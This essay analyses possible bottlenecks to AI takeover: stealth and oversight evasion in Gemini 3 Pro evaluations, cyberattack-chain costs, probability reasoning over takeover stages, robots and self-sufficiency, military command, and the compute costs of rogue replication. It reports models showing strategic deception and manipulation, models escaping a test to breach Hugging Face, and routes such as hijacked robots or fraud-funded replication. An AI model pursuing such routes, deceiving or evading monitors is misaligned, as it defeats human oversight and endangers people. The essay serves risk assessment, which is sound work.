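Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) makes what amounts to a bottleneck claim about misalignment. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in limited circumstances. Google DeepMind still judged this very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not good enough at situational awareness or stealth (getting around oversight). Its researchers had argued that a model would need basic situational awareness and the stealth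 of a top human to do severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges.

This form of argument is sound. If every route to some harm needs stealth, and a model clearly lacks it, then the model cannot cause that harm, however good it is at everything else. But the conclusion depends on whether the testers drew out the model's best performance and whether the level of stealth judged necessary is right.

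The required level is usually the weaker part of a bottleneck claim, because it depends on the resistance the AI meets, which tests on a model can't show. An agent that could not fool Google DeepMind's monitors might do well at a company that barely checks its agents' work.

The choice of what to measure can also change the answer. To test manipulation, Google DeepMind recruited 610 people. Some discussed a topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, while others read flashcards with common arguments. Gemini 3 Pro had more effect than the flashcards on most measures of belief and behaviour, such as willingness to sign a petition, but not significantly more than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. In separate simulated conversations, it used manipulative cues more often than the older model. An evaluator who only counted those cues would have reported that the newer model was better at influencing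 people, although the test on people found no significant improvement.

High scores are also hard to interpret, because many tests use a weakness that the designers planted or already knew about, so the model is looking for something that certainly exists. *FrontierCyber*, a set of hacking tests from the AI security company Irregular, uses real systems with no prescribed way in and gives every model the same starting conditions. This makes the comparison more realistic, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about what level a takeover would require.

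### Estimating the time and cost of each step

Researchers have a long record of real cyberattacks to study, but no such record of AI takeovers. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used this record to decide what to test. Their study is the clearest example of a bottleneck analysis that leads to measurements.

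They started with more than 12,000 recorded cases of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks. From these and other incident records, they drew up seven typical attack chains, such as phishing and malware. An attack chain is the sequence of stages from initial research on a target to the attacker's final goal.

To find the bottlenecks, the researchers examined detailed reconstructions of past breaches, then asked ten security experts at Google to assess 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards. Each expert took two attacks and estimated how many days of work and how much money a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each stage without AI. For seven of the attacks, two experts made estimates and could revise them after seeing each other's reasoning. For the other six, a second expert commented on the first one's estimates. The researchers converted the working days into dollars using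 a salary of $500,000, and defined a bottleneck as any stage that made up at least 10% of the total cost.

| Stage of the attack | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck, out of 13 | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing tools | 9 | 36% |
| Gathering information | 7 | 19% |
| Acting on the final objective | 5 | 18% |
| Exploiting a weakness | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Remote control | 3 | 6% |
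| Installation | 2 | 3% |

These bottlenecks differ from a binding bottleneck because an attack can have several at once under the 10% rule. These 13 attacks had 34 in total, or between two and three each on average. Removing even the largest has a limited effect on the total resources required. If AI let attackers prepare tools without using any resources, the average attack would still need 64% of the original total.

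With so few cases, one unusual attack can also change which stage looks most expensive. Acting on the final objective cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 if the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds is excluded. This problem would be far worse for takeovers, since there are no cases at all.

Cost can also be a poor measure of difficulty. The experts estimated the costs of famous attacks that had largely worked, so their sample left out attempts that defenders stopped early. A stage that defeats most attackers might look cheap when only those who got past it are counted. Cost also matters most to an attacker who knows how to do every step but is short of time or money. It doesn't measure the obstacle facing an AI that cannot do some step at all.

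After finding the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues chose 50 hacking challenges that tested the skills involved. The model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, could use up to 30 commands to find a hidden piece of text in each one. It solved 11: both of the simplest, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It succeeded on 40% of the challenges about avoiding detection, but only about 6% of those about exploiting weaknesses in software. Most earlier tests had concentrated on exploiting weaknesses, so the bottleneck analysis led the researchers to test an area where the model was stronger and which others had tested less.

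Those scores are now out of date. Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, and by November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11. Google DeepMind counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 10 to 200 attempts, which is a lenient standard if failed attempts would alert a defender. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of Google DeepMind's 13 harder challenges, which each required carrying out an attack from beginning to end.

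The contrast between 11 out of 12 and 0 out of 13 is the most useful result for thinking about takeover. A model with an 11/12 chance at each of four independent stages would complete all four about 70% of the time, but Gemini 3 Pro did far worse. The new challenges may have had harder stages, or the model may have struggled to connect one stage to the next; the scores don't show which. An analyst who had tested only the separate skills would have thought the model much closer to completing the whole attack than it was.

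The claim that AI could not carry out a whole attack did not hold for long either. It would have had good support in November 2025 but none by July 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *The AI Security Landscape* that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking tests, and that a version of OpenAI's GPT 5.5 solved a complex simulated network built by the UK AI Security Institute. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. CSIS describes the models as having completed much of the ladder autonomously.

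### Reasoning from past technologies

History is most useful for estimating how long things take. Steckler, for instance, argues that the US military is unlikely to hand control to AI quickly because it has been slow to replace old equipment. If a type of organization has always needed decades to adopt a new technology, a forecast that it will adopt AI in two years needs a specific reason why this time is different.

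People usually dispute whether there is such a reason. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, replies to an article that treats AI as a normal technology, whose adoption could take decades because people will worry about its safety. The group rejects both the idea that advanced AI will spread slowly and the idea that its progress has strict speed limits.

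Historical comparisons alone can't settle this, because the answer depends on which technologies one picks. AI has progressed at very different speeds in different fields. CSIS finds that threats have become real faster in cybersecurity than elsewhere, because the work happens online and developers can easily check whether a model has done it correctly. Biology still requires materials and laboratories. A single historical rate for "new technology" would therefore be wrong for at least one of these two fields.

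Historians of technology usually measure how quickly a typical organization adopts a technology, but a misaligned AI might need only a few incautious organizations. As an invented example, if 1% of 5,000 organizations gave an AI wide powers within a year, that would be 50 organizations, even if the typical one waited two decades. Slow adoption is a stronger argument when the AI needs one specific institution, such as a national army, and cannot choose the most careless.

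### Is there a single bottleneck at all?

Steckler accepts that no single obstacle to a military takeover is insurmountable, but he thinks takeover is improbable because an AI would have to get past all of them. He calls this "compounding unlikelihood". It is his main argument, and it does not depend on finding a single bottleneck.

Steckler's argument is compatible with a bottleneck. In the earlier example with robots only, the AI's chance of success was about 1%, and robots still mattered much more than anything else. A scenario lacks a single bottleneck only if its obstacles are about equally hard. If an AI must complete four independent steps and has a 0.5 chance at each, its overall chance is 0.0625, and making any one step certain would double it. Steckler's argument is about how small the overall chance is, so it depends on whether multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives a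 sensible answer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thinks that multiplying the estimated probabilities of a scenario's stages often gives an unreliable result. His essay *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses an example from the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which makes the overall chance 0.5⁶, or about 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination. Silver's estimates for the two remaining stages implied a 25% chance.

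Yudkowsky blames three habits. People estimate the probability of a late stage from how things look today, when they should assume that all the earlier stages have succeeded. They overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can push an estimate towards zero by listing more stages. For example, ten stages at 80% each give 11%, while ten at 98% give 82%, but few people feel comfortable saying 98% about anything speculative.

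A single election can't show that a 2% forecast was wrong. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a more cautious encyclopedia entry on the idea, accepts that a low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable. Its criticism is that if Trump had won four stages, he was probably stronger than Silver had assumed, and so had a better than 50% chance at each of the other two.

The same thing can happen with takeover. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI needs four steps and has a 0.5 chance at each. This time, all four depend on how good the AI is at planning, which nobody knows in advance. There is a 0.5 chance that it is a strong planner, with a 0.9 chance at every step, and a 0.5 chance that it is a weak one, with a 0.1 chance at every step. Each step still has a 0.5 chance when considered on its own, but the chance of completing all four is

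0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ = 0.328

This is about five times the 0.0625 a forecaster would get by treating the steps as independent, because success at the first step makes it likely that the AI is a strong planner, which raises the chance of success at the next.

| Step | Chance on its own | Chance if every earlier step succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
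| 4 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| All four, by multiplying the column | 0.06 | 0.33 |

A weaker correlation between the steps still raises the overall probability. If strong planners had a 0.7 chance of success at each step and weak ones 0.3, the overall probability would be 0.124, about twice the estimate that treats the steps as independent.

The link also changes the bottleneck. With the 0.9 and 0.1 figures, making any one step certain raises the total only from 0.328 to 0.365, but making it certain that the AI is a strong planner raises it to 0.656. An analyst who looked only at the list of steps would conclude there was no bottleneck, because the list leaves out the ability all four steps depend on.

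An AI's early success can also make later steps harder by alerting people to the danger. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two steps a 0.5 chance, but success at the first would lower the chance of the second to 0.3. The chance that both succeed is then 0.15, not the 0.25 found by treating the steps as independent. Steckler argues along these lines that the physical changes a takeover requires would take a long time, and that the world would become more alert to AI risks meanwhile. Whether early success makes later steps easier or harder for a misaligned AI is probably the most important disagreement here, and arithmetic cannot resolve it.

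Sotala worries that discussions of AI risk overlook alternatives by focusing on one story, in which a superintelligent AI escapes and takes over, and that critics then rightly object to the story's many specific details. He argues that the risk is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several routes could lead to disaster. For example, an AI might escape, its owners might release it to keep up with competitors, or it might stay officially confined while nobody dares to ignore its advice.

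Steckler describes three alternative ways an AI could deal with armed forces: seize their weapons, build its own, or get their leaders to stand down. If each had an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 14%.

Not all of Sotala's alternatives are routes to takeover, however. In one of his scenarios, several AIs rebel early because each fears that a rival will act first, and they do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Humans would still be in control at the end, so adding this scenario's probability to an estimate of takeover would make the estimate too high.

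Sceptics have replied to both of these criticisms. Yudkowsky's worst example of the fallacy was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) answered that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and that he saw only one likely path to revival, so he had no important alternatives to add. He agreed that it is very hard to imagine properly that several surprising things have already happened. But he defended the method because working through the steps makes people notice what could go wrong. Businesses use it successfully to predict how many customers will get through each step to a purchase.

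The business case is encouraging for the method but not very similar to takeover. A business can count how many of the earlier customers who reached each step dropped out there, while forecasters of takeover have to guess the equivalent figures. Still, two examples of failure don't establish that the method usually fails, and Kaufman was right to ask for more examples.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* (TFD) adds that a long list of alternatives can mislead in the same way as a long list of stages. Suppose someone names ten independent routes to takeover and gives each a modest-sounding 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 40%. If the right figure for each was 0.5%, the total should have been about 5%. Calling a risk "disjunctive" without giving numbers can also mislead in this way, and the error is harder to see.

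*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, also applies the compounding argument to human safety. It describes four ways in which humanity might avoid destruction by AI: the science proves too difficult, governments ban the research, powerful AIs have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Any one would be enough, so destruction requires all four to fail. If each had an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of destruction would be about 6%. But a cause that made several fail together, such as intense competition between countries, would raise that chance, just as a shared planning ability raised the AI's chance above. An argument from the number of safeguards therefore needs the same careful check for shared weaknesses as an argument from the number of obstacles.

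Breaking a takeover into steps is still reasonable, but the total probability is not very informative if it depends mainly on how many steps are listed. It helps to make each probability conditional on the earlier steps and to identify anything that affects several steps at once.

### A checklist for bottleneck claims

CSIS recommends that tests of dangerous capabilities specify the harmful outcome, the actor and what it already has, the obstacle that AI weakens, and the human and physical constraints that remain. A claim about the bottleneck to a takeover needs similar detail. The table makes the vague claim that "persuasion is the bottleneck" more precise by answering six questions about it. The answers are illustrative, and the resulting claim may well be false.

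| Question | Example of an answer |
|---|---|
| What is the endpoint? | AI systems control a national government, and humans cannot regain control. |
| Which routes does the claim cover? | Routes in which officials knowingly or unknowingly carry out an AI's instructions. It excludes routes that rely on force. |
| What level does the AI need? | It can keep enough senior officials cooperating for a year, even if one of them reports it. |
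| At what date is the claim true? | December 2026, for the strongest models inside AI companies. |
| Which substitutes has the analyst considered? | Impersonating officials, paying them, or waiting until the government hands decisions to AI voluntarily. |
| What evidence would refute it? | In realistic exercises, AI agents keep officials' cooperation but still fail because they lose track of the plan; or a government gives AI systems the relevant powers without anyone having been persuaded by an AI. |

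## Is physical action the bottleneck?

Physical action is a strong candidate for the bottleneck if an AI has to survive after every human is gone, but a weaker one if it only has to control human institutions, because people would keep repairing power lines and staffing factories as long as they cooperated.

In January 2026, Cotra defined the more demanding endpoint, a self-sufficient AI population. Such a population consists of AI systems and the chips, factories, power supply and robots that support them, and it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

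### What self-sufficiency would take

Such a population would first need robots to maintain the power stations and the grid, and to repair and eventually replace the buildings and machines that keep the chips running. To multiply, the AIs might begin by making their software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips, but eventually they would need more chips. That would mean mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching circuits into them with lithography machines, and building new data centres and power stations. Cotra adds that over the longer term they would have to find new energy sources and raw materials as the old ones ran short, adapt to the heat and pollution from their own factories, and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

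Cotra's definition depends on what companies have installed as well as what AI can do. An AI might be able to run every machine in a power station, but if its owners still used people for that work, the station could fail soon after the people died. But Cotra expects AI companies, chip makers and their suppliers to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, and she is sceptical that regulation, habit or physical limits would delay them by more than a couple of years.

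In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin likewise argues that an AI would need its own robotic infrastructure to rule after humanity was gone, but not to rule over living people. He sees chip factories as the main difficulty. He guesses that building the infrastructure might take about a year, which is hard to reconcile with his view that it would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy. Other countries might also notice the construction and attack before the AI could finish.

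Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, thinks that stories about extinction pass over physical action too quickly. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026), he objects to *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which a superintelligent AI kills humanity in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. He argues that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that nobody could prepare a simultaneous worldwide attack unnoticed. He attributes the mistake to a misleading comparison with chess, where it is safe to bet on the stronger player without knowing which moves will win. In his view, intelligence doesn't guarantee success in the same way when the obstacles are distance, weight and shortages of material.

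The objection is strongest against a fast, secret build-up. Cotra's forecast doesn't depend on secrecy, because companies would install the robots openly and for profit. The AIs would have to act against humans only at the end. Shipping and construction would still take time, but people would be working hard to speed them up.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra wrote in January that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks this is far too soon. The two debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, with Clara Collier as moderator. Lee put the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, and his median estimate was fifty years. He also thought there was a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

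Lee's main reason is that machines that already work can still take a long time to spread. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's wheeled delivery robots were bringing people lunch. He wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Waymo's driverless taxis work too, and Lee expects them to take years to replace most taxis with drivers. He thinks that once someone has built a humanoid robot with all the necessary human abilities, it will take another ten to twenty years to produce 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

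He admitted he didn't know exactly why Starship hadn't grown faster, though he suspected maintenance work and thin profits. If profit was the obstacle, the example is less relevant to chip factories, where Collier pointed out that the reward for automation looks much larger, than to the many less profitable jobs those factories depend on.

Lee had also said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. He and Cotra therefore disagree mainly about whether existing robot bodies are good enough and how quickly manufacturers could make enough of them.

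### Brains or bodies

Humanoid robots are no longer rare. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that manufacturers shipped over 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months. Nobody has an exact count. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates for the first half of the year ranging from 19,100 worldwide to over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Counterpoint's figure for the same period is about 22,000, nearly four times that of a year earlier.

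Few of these robots do industrial work. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives Counterpoint's breakdown of shipments for the first half of 2026. Entertainment, education, research and data collection accounted for over 60%, and guiding visitors or shoppers for another 19%. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and logistics for 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Sales are only indirect evidence of ability, since a robot that could do a factory job might still cost more than the worker, but they suggest that few employers yet think a humanoid is worth buying for its labour.

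Cotra suspects that the main problem with robots is their software, as she thinks it was with self-driving cars. If so, better software could make every suitable existing robot useful at about the same time, and the longer that software took to develop, the more robots there would be for it to run on.

The AI that controls robots has lagged behind chatbots partly because it has less training data. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* notes that language models can learn from enormous amounts of text, while nobody has a comparable record of physical movement. Practice is also expensive, because a robot has to attempt each task in real time and may break something. Google once ran an "arm farm" where robots attempted tasks around the clock, but later closed it. Simulation could supply more practice, though the magazine expects it to help more with planning and coarse movements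 than with fine finger control. Some of the humanoids in Counterpoint's count are now collecting movement data in training centres.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are inadequate too, especially their hands. According to figures quoted in Inference Magazine, an average man can lift about 20 kg with each hand, while a NASA robot hand managed 9 kg and a well-known commercial one 4 kg. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, compared with 17 sensors in one robot hand and 94 in another. These figures are old, and counting sensors is a crude measure of touch. But the roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued, in Collier's summary, that engineers don't even have sensors that can record the signals a robot would need to learn from. Others reply that robots could sense objects in different ways, just as self-driving cars use radar and lasers as well as cameras.

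One way to tell whether a robot is limited by its body or its software is to have a person operate it by remote control. If the operator can do the job, the body is good enough and only the software is missing. A reader of Inference Magazine argued similarly that people learn to use an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, so a truly superior AI should manage at least as well. The reader recalled a video, probably at least ten years old, of such a robot tidying a messy house. This supports Cotra on housework, but not on jobs that the human operator couldn't do either. A video also can't show whether the robot would still be working a month later.

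Durability may be a more serious problem than clumsy hands. Lee contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. He thinks clumsy hands would be tolerable because, if robots were cheap and reliable, people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, told Global Times (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026) that building a working prototype, designing a product for mass production and setting up long-term maintenance are entirely separate challenges.

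Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that the robots' bodies were good enough and output was doubling every year. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs would then fall predictably, but not that reliability would improve predictably. For illustration, if output started at 50,000 robots a year, close to the present rate, and doubled every year for ten years, it would reach about 51 million a year.

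| How long each robot lasts | Robots in working order after ten years |
|---|---|
| Five years | about 99 million |
| One year | about 51 million |
| One week | about 1 million |

The same factories would support 100 times as many working robots in the best case as in the worst. Closing that gap through higher output alone would take between six and seven more doublings. Ten years of doubling is therefore enough for Cotra's forecast only if the robots also last, which shipment figures don't measure.

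Better AI should help engineers design longer-lasting robots, but they would still have to build and test them. Inference Magazine describes projects to develop artificial muscles and electronic skin, funded by the British research agency ARIA. An AI could suggest how to arrange the sensors in a skin, but simulations can't fully replace testing the material through a month of heavy use. George Hotz, whose company makes a device about as complex as a mobile phone, makes the point more bluntly in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026). He argues that faster thinking doesn't shorten the delays when suppliers send the wrong part, components fail for no obvious reason, a cheap shipment from China spends three weeks at sea, or a chip takes three months to make.

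If a robot needed eight successive versions of a chip, for example, the chips alone would take two years, however intelligent the designer. An AI could reduce the number of rounds by simulating more of the work or testing many versions at once. Delays this long fit within Cotra's ten years, but they make it much less plausible that a superintelligence could rebuild industry in a few months.

### The last 1% of each job

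Even if robots are durable, people might still have to do many small pieces of work that add up to a great deal. Lee expects companies to keep buying specialised machines, which are cheaper than humanoids and easier to repair, and to pay a person to do whatever the machine can't. A robot bolted to the factory floor might do 90% of a task if someone sets a box of parts beside it. Outside factories, workers climb telephone poles to replace cables and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect them. A mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of its work needs that person on site.

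An invented example shows why this makes the last workers so hard to replace. Suppose an AI population depends on 20 million workers at 500,000 sites, and machines take over 99% of the hours. If the remaining work could all be done in one place, it would take only 200,000 people. But if every site needs someone on hand day and night, each needs just over four people to cover the 168 hours in a week, or more than two million in total. To get down to a few thousand, nearly every site would have to run without people.

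Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the physical work. She thinks physical tasks will follow a similar pattern to intellectual ones. Programmers first automated arithmetic and chess with specialised methods. Models then learned to code, converse and write essays at about the same time, because developers had trained them on a very broad range of text. The comparison supports her forecast if robot developers can find equally broad data, which they currently lack.

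AIs would need some knowledge that people have but haven't written down, which researchers call tacit knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, and thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

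Cotra answered that companies may already have trained AI systems on this work, because automating it would be profitable, or that the AIs may be intelligent enough to start from the textbooks, do the job badly and improve by trial and error. Lee questioned the profit, saying that machines probably do most of the routine work in chip factories already and that it wasn't clear replacing the remaining people would make a factory run much faster. Cotra replied that AI companies are already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes their chips, so there will be pressure to build more factories. Lee agreed that this would be profitable, but said he didn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view.

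His thought experiment also removes the workers without warning. An AI that planned to outlive humanity could wait until it had learned what the workers knew, perhaps by running the factories alongside them for years. The obscure suppliers further up the chain are probably the harder cases, where, as Collier noted, companies have less incentive to automate.

An AI might not need robots. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing laboratory research that produces small, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and she thinks it is hard to justify giving this a very low probability. Lee accepts that enough intelligent AIs would probably find something, but thinks it might take decades to develop. If such machines were possible within a few years, robots wouldn't be the bottleneck even for an AI that meant to kill everyone. Neither Cotra nor Lee offered direct evidence about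 how likely that is.

### People in place of robots

An AI that can direct people needs robots less. Cotra raised the possibility that workers wearing head cameras and earpieces could do the physical work while the AI supplies the expertise. Lee thinks this could be feasible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, although he hopes nobody would put up with it.

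Payment is probably the easiest way to get people to do the work, because they don't have to agree with the AI or even know about it. A technician who services a data centre does the same job whoever gives the orders. An AI in control of an ordinary company would already employ many of the workers it needed. Payment works less well for plainly criminal work, for which the AI would need people who believed in its cause or were too frightened to refuse. Believers are scarcer than employees, and any of them might change their mind and report the AI. Coercion requires someone to watch the workers and a threat they take seriously, so an AI without armed force would struggle to coerce more than a few.

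How far people can replace robots depends on how many people the AI needs. Cotra guessed that tens of millions of workers sustain the current AI population, and Lee agreed. She thought the number could plausibly fall to thousands, with millions of robots doing the rest of the work. Lee didn't find that plausible, though he wasn't sure whether the right figure was millions or hundreds of millions.

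Suppose that one person in 10,000 (another invented figure) would knowingly help an AI against the rest of humanity. In a world of eight billion, that is 800,000 people. If the AI needed 5,000 workers, it could choose the helpers with the right skills and gather them in one place. If it needed 20 million, willing helpers would fill only 4% of the jobs, and the rest would have to go to people who didn't know what they were working for or had no choice. Twenty million workers also need food, hospitals and schools for their children, so the AI would have to keep a whole society running. This is why Cotra thinks a small group of defectors or coerced people becomes so important to takeover scenarios once the number of workers needed falls to thousands or hundreds. She would like someone to track that number.

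Needing tens of millions of people is less of an obstacle to controlling institutions. Governments of large countries already depend on that many, and most workers do their jobs without regularly reconsidering whether to support the government. But workers could strike, and a strike at the power stations would be worse for an AI than for human rulers, who can live without electricity. Dependence on people therefore doesn't rule out AI control, but it gives them a way to resist that they would lose once robots could do their jobs. At this endpoint, limited influence over people is likely to constrain the AI more than a lack of robots.

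### Armed force

Human rulers can send troops against people who refuse to cooperate. An AI could do the same only if it had troops or weapons that would obey it. Steckler thinks getting them is much harder than AI safety researchers tend to assume. In the most common story, an AI takes over drones and other weapons that the military itself has put under AI control. For this story, he cites Khursheed and Turner's *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over* (August 2026) as a summary of the field.

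If the AI built its own weapons instead, it would need automated factories or enough willing workers, so it would face the same difficulties with robots and helpers as an AI seeking self-sufficiency. To make armies stand down, it could threaten or persuade their leaders, or gain control of something, such as a nuclear arsenal, so dangerous that nobody would dare to fight back.

Steckler's evidence is strongest against the idea that an AI could seize existing weapons. The US military has over two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and most of its equipment is guarded, needs people to operate it and isn't connected to the internet. Steckler alone was responsible for about $400 million worth, including attack helicopters. Even drones need people, since soldiers switch on the small ones by hand and load larger ones onto catapults. Steckler also argues that the military replaces old equipment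 slowly. Some cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and a nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019.

All this makes it unlikely that an AI could defeat the US military by hacking its weapons in the next few years. It is weaker evidence that an AI couldn't stop the military with an order to stand down, because having a human crew in a tank doesn't help if the crew obeys. Soldiers may refuse a plainly unlawful order, but an order to stay in barracks will rarely be plainly unlawful.

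In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Steckler (2026) finds that the obstacles to military AI are large in peacetime and in limited wars, but that a total war against an equal opponent would reduce most of them. To mass-produce autonomous drones, the United States would still need far more manufacturing capacity and would have to replace Chinese components that currently have no substitutes. China presumably has less trouble obtaining those components, so an argument based on the US military may not hold for every army.

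In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Stefan Torges (2026) of the research organisation Forethought explains why replacing soldiers with machines would matter so much. He describes an army as a network in which each level turns a broad order into narrower ones for the level below. People at every level can question, delay or refuse an order, so one corrupt commander can't easily turn the whole force. Perfectly obedient machines would pass the order on, so in the extreme case a single hack, coup or misaligned system at the top could turn a decisive share of the army against the government.

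The danger rises well before that point, because it depends on how few people or systems control a decisive share of the force. The US Air Force is already developing drones that fly in small groups directed by one crewed aircraft. They would replace human pilots, who could refuse orders. Torges expects competition to push countries further in this direction.

Torges and Steckler can both be right. Steckler gives evidence that armies will be slow to hand over control, and Torges gives reasons to fear the result if they do. Both are writing about control of institutions. An AI that commanded an automated army could overthrow a government long before becoming self-sufficient, while people still made the fuel and spare parts. Torges thinks commanders have good reason to limit how much of the force any one system can reach, because this also protects their own control. They have less reason to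 accept checks on their own orders.

Civilian robots could cause great harm without any army's cooperation. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), warns that a single software update may be enough to make millions of robots serve a hostile state or a misaligned AI. This total includes self-driving vehicles and drones, so it is far larger than the number of humanoids. An attacker who found a flaw common to many robot models could use them all at once. In one of the paper's scenarios, hijacked machines attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, putting a million people at risk and disrupting a third of US container shipping capacity.

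This matters more for sabotage and mass harm than for lasting control. Vermeer and colleagues expect such an attack to destroy public trust in robots, so an AI that launched one would probably lose access to most of the machines it had used. If it still depended on imported chips and spare parts, it would also have cut off some of its own supplies.

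## Is money or computing power the bottleneck?

An AI that relies on hired people and rented chips has to keep paying for both. How serious an obstacle this is depends on where the AI runs. It needs an income for as long as it wants to keep operating if it rents its own machines, but it may need no money of its own if it runs on its developer's machines, because the developer pays.

### The cost of staying in operation

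A running copy of an AI occupies chips, and when the payments stop, the provider rents those chips to someone else. The file that contains the model might survive on a disk, but a stored file can't earn money or carry out a plan. The cost of staying in operation is

cost = copies × chips per copy × hourly price per chip × hours

According to an October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), Amazon rents out eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, for $47.757 an hour, or about $5.97 per chip, paid in advance. If one copy needs all eight, a year costs

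1 × 8 × $5.97 × 8,760 ≈ $418,000

and a thousand such copies cost $418 million. Other providers charge less. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, quotes a market median of about $3.39 per chip, which would bring the yearly cost of one copy down to $238,000.

The number of chips per copy is harder to estimate than the price. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model that took up five terabytes (an invented size) would need at least 63 of them. Renting the eight servers to hold them would cost about $3.3 million a year. But the same chips can run many copies of the model at once. If those eight servers could run 500 copies, each copy would have to earn only 76 cents an hour to cover its share of the rent. The AI can't rent one five-hundredth of the servers, though, so it needs $382 an hour before the first copy can run.

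An AI could avoid this upfront cost by paying to use its developer's public service, as ordinary customers do, but the developer could then cut off its access.

Once the AI has its servers, the number of copies matters less than what each one earns. If the average copy earns more per hour than its share of the server rent, the profits can pay for more copies, as in Karnofsky's argument. Growth stops when the AI runs out of customers or someone notices it.

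Chips can also be scarce at any reasonable price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in early 2026, providers had sold out of every type of chip available to rent on demand, and anyone who already had chips would not give them up. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Such shortages probably favour established companies with good credit over an unknown customer. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that acquiring cryptocurrency is virtually the same as acquiring resources, because it is so easily exchanged for goods and services. That goes too far when the goods are sold out or the seller wants to know who is buying.

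### Could a rogue population support itself?

METR has worked on this question since 2023, when it proposed testing whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) summarizes the sequence METR had in mind, in which an agent makes money, buys computing power and uses it to run more agents. METR did not require the agent to steal its own model from its developer first.

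In 2024 METR published a longer analysis of what it called rogue replication. It reasoned that agents willing to break the law could support themselves on a small share of what online fraud already earns, and that too many businesses own, rent out and resell chips for anyone to exclude a determined buyer. It found no decisive barrier to a large population of rogue agents. That finding concerned obstacles in the outside world, and at the time no AI could do most of the work involved.

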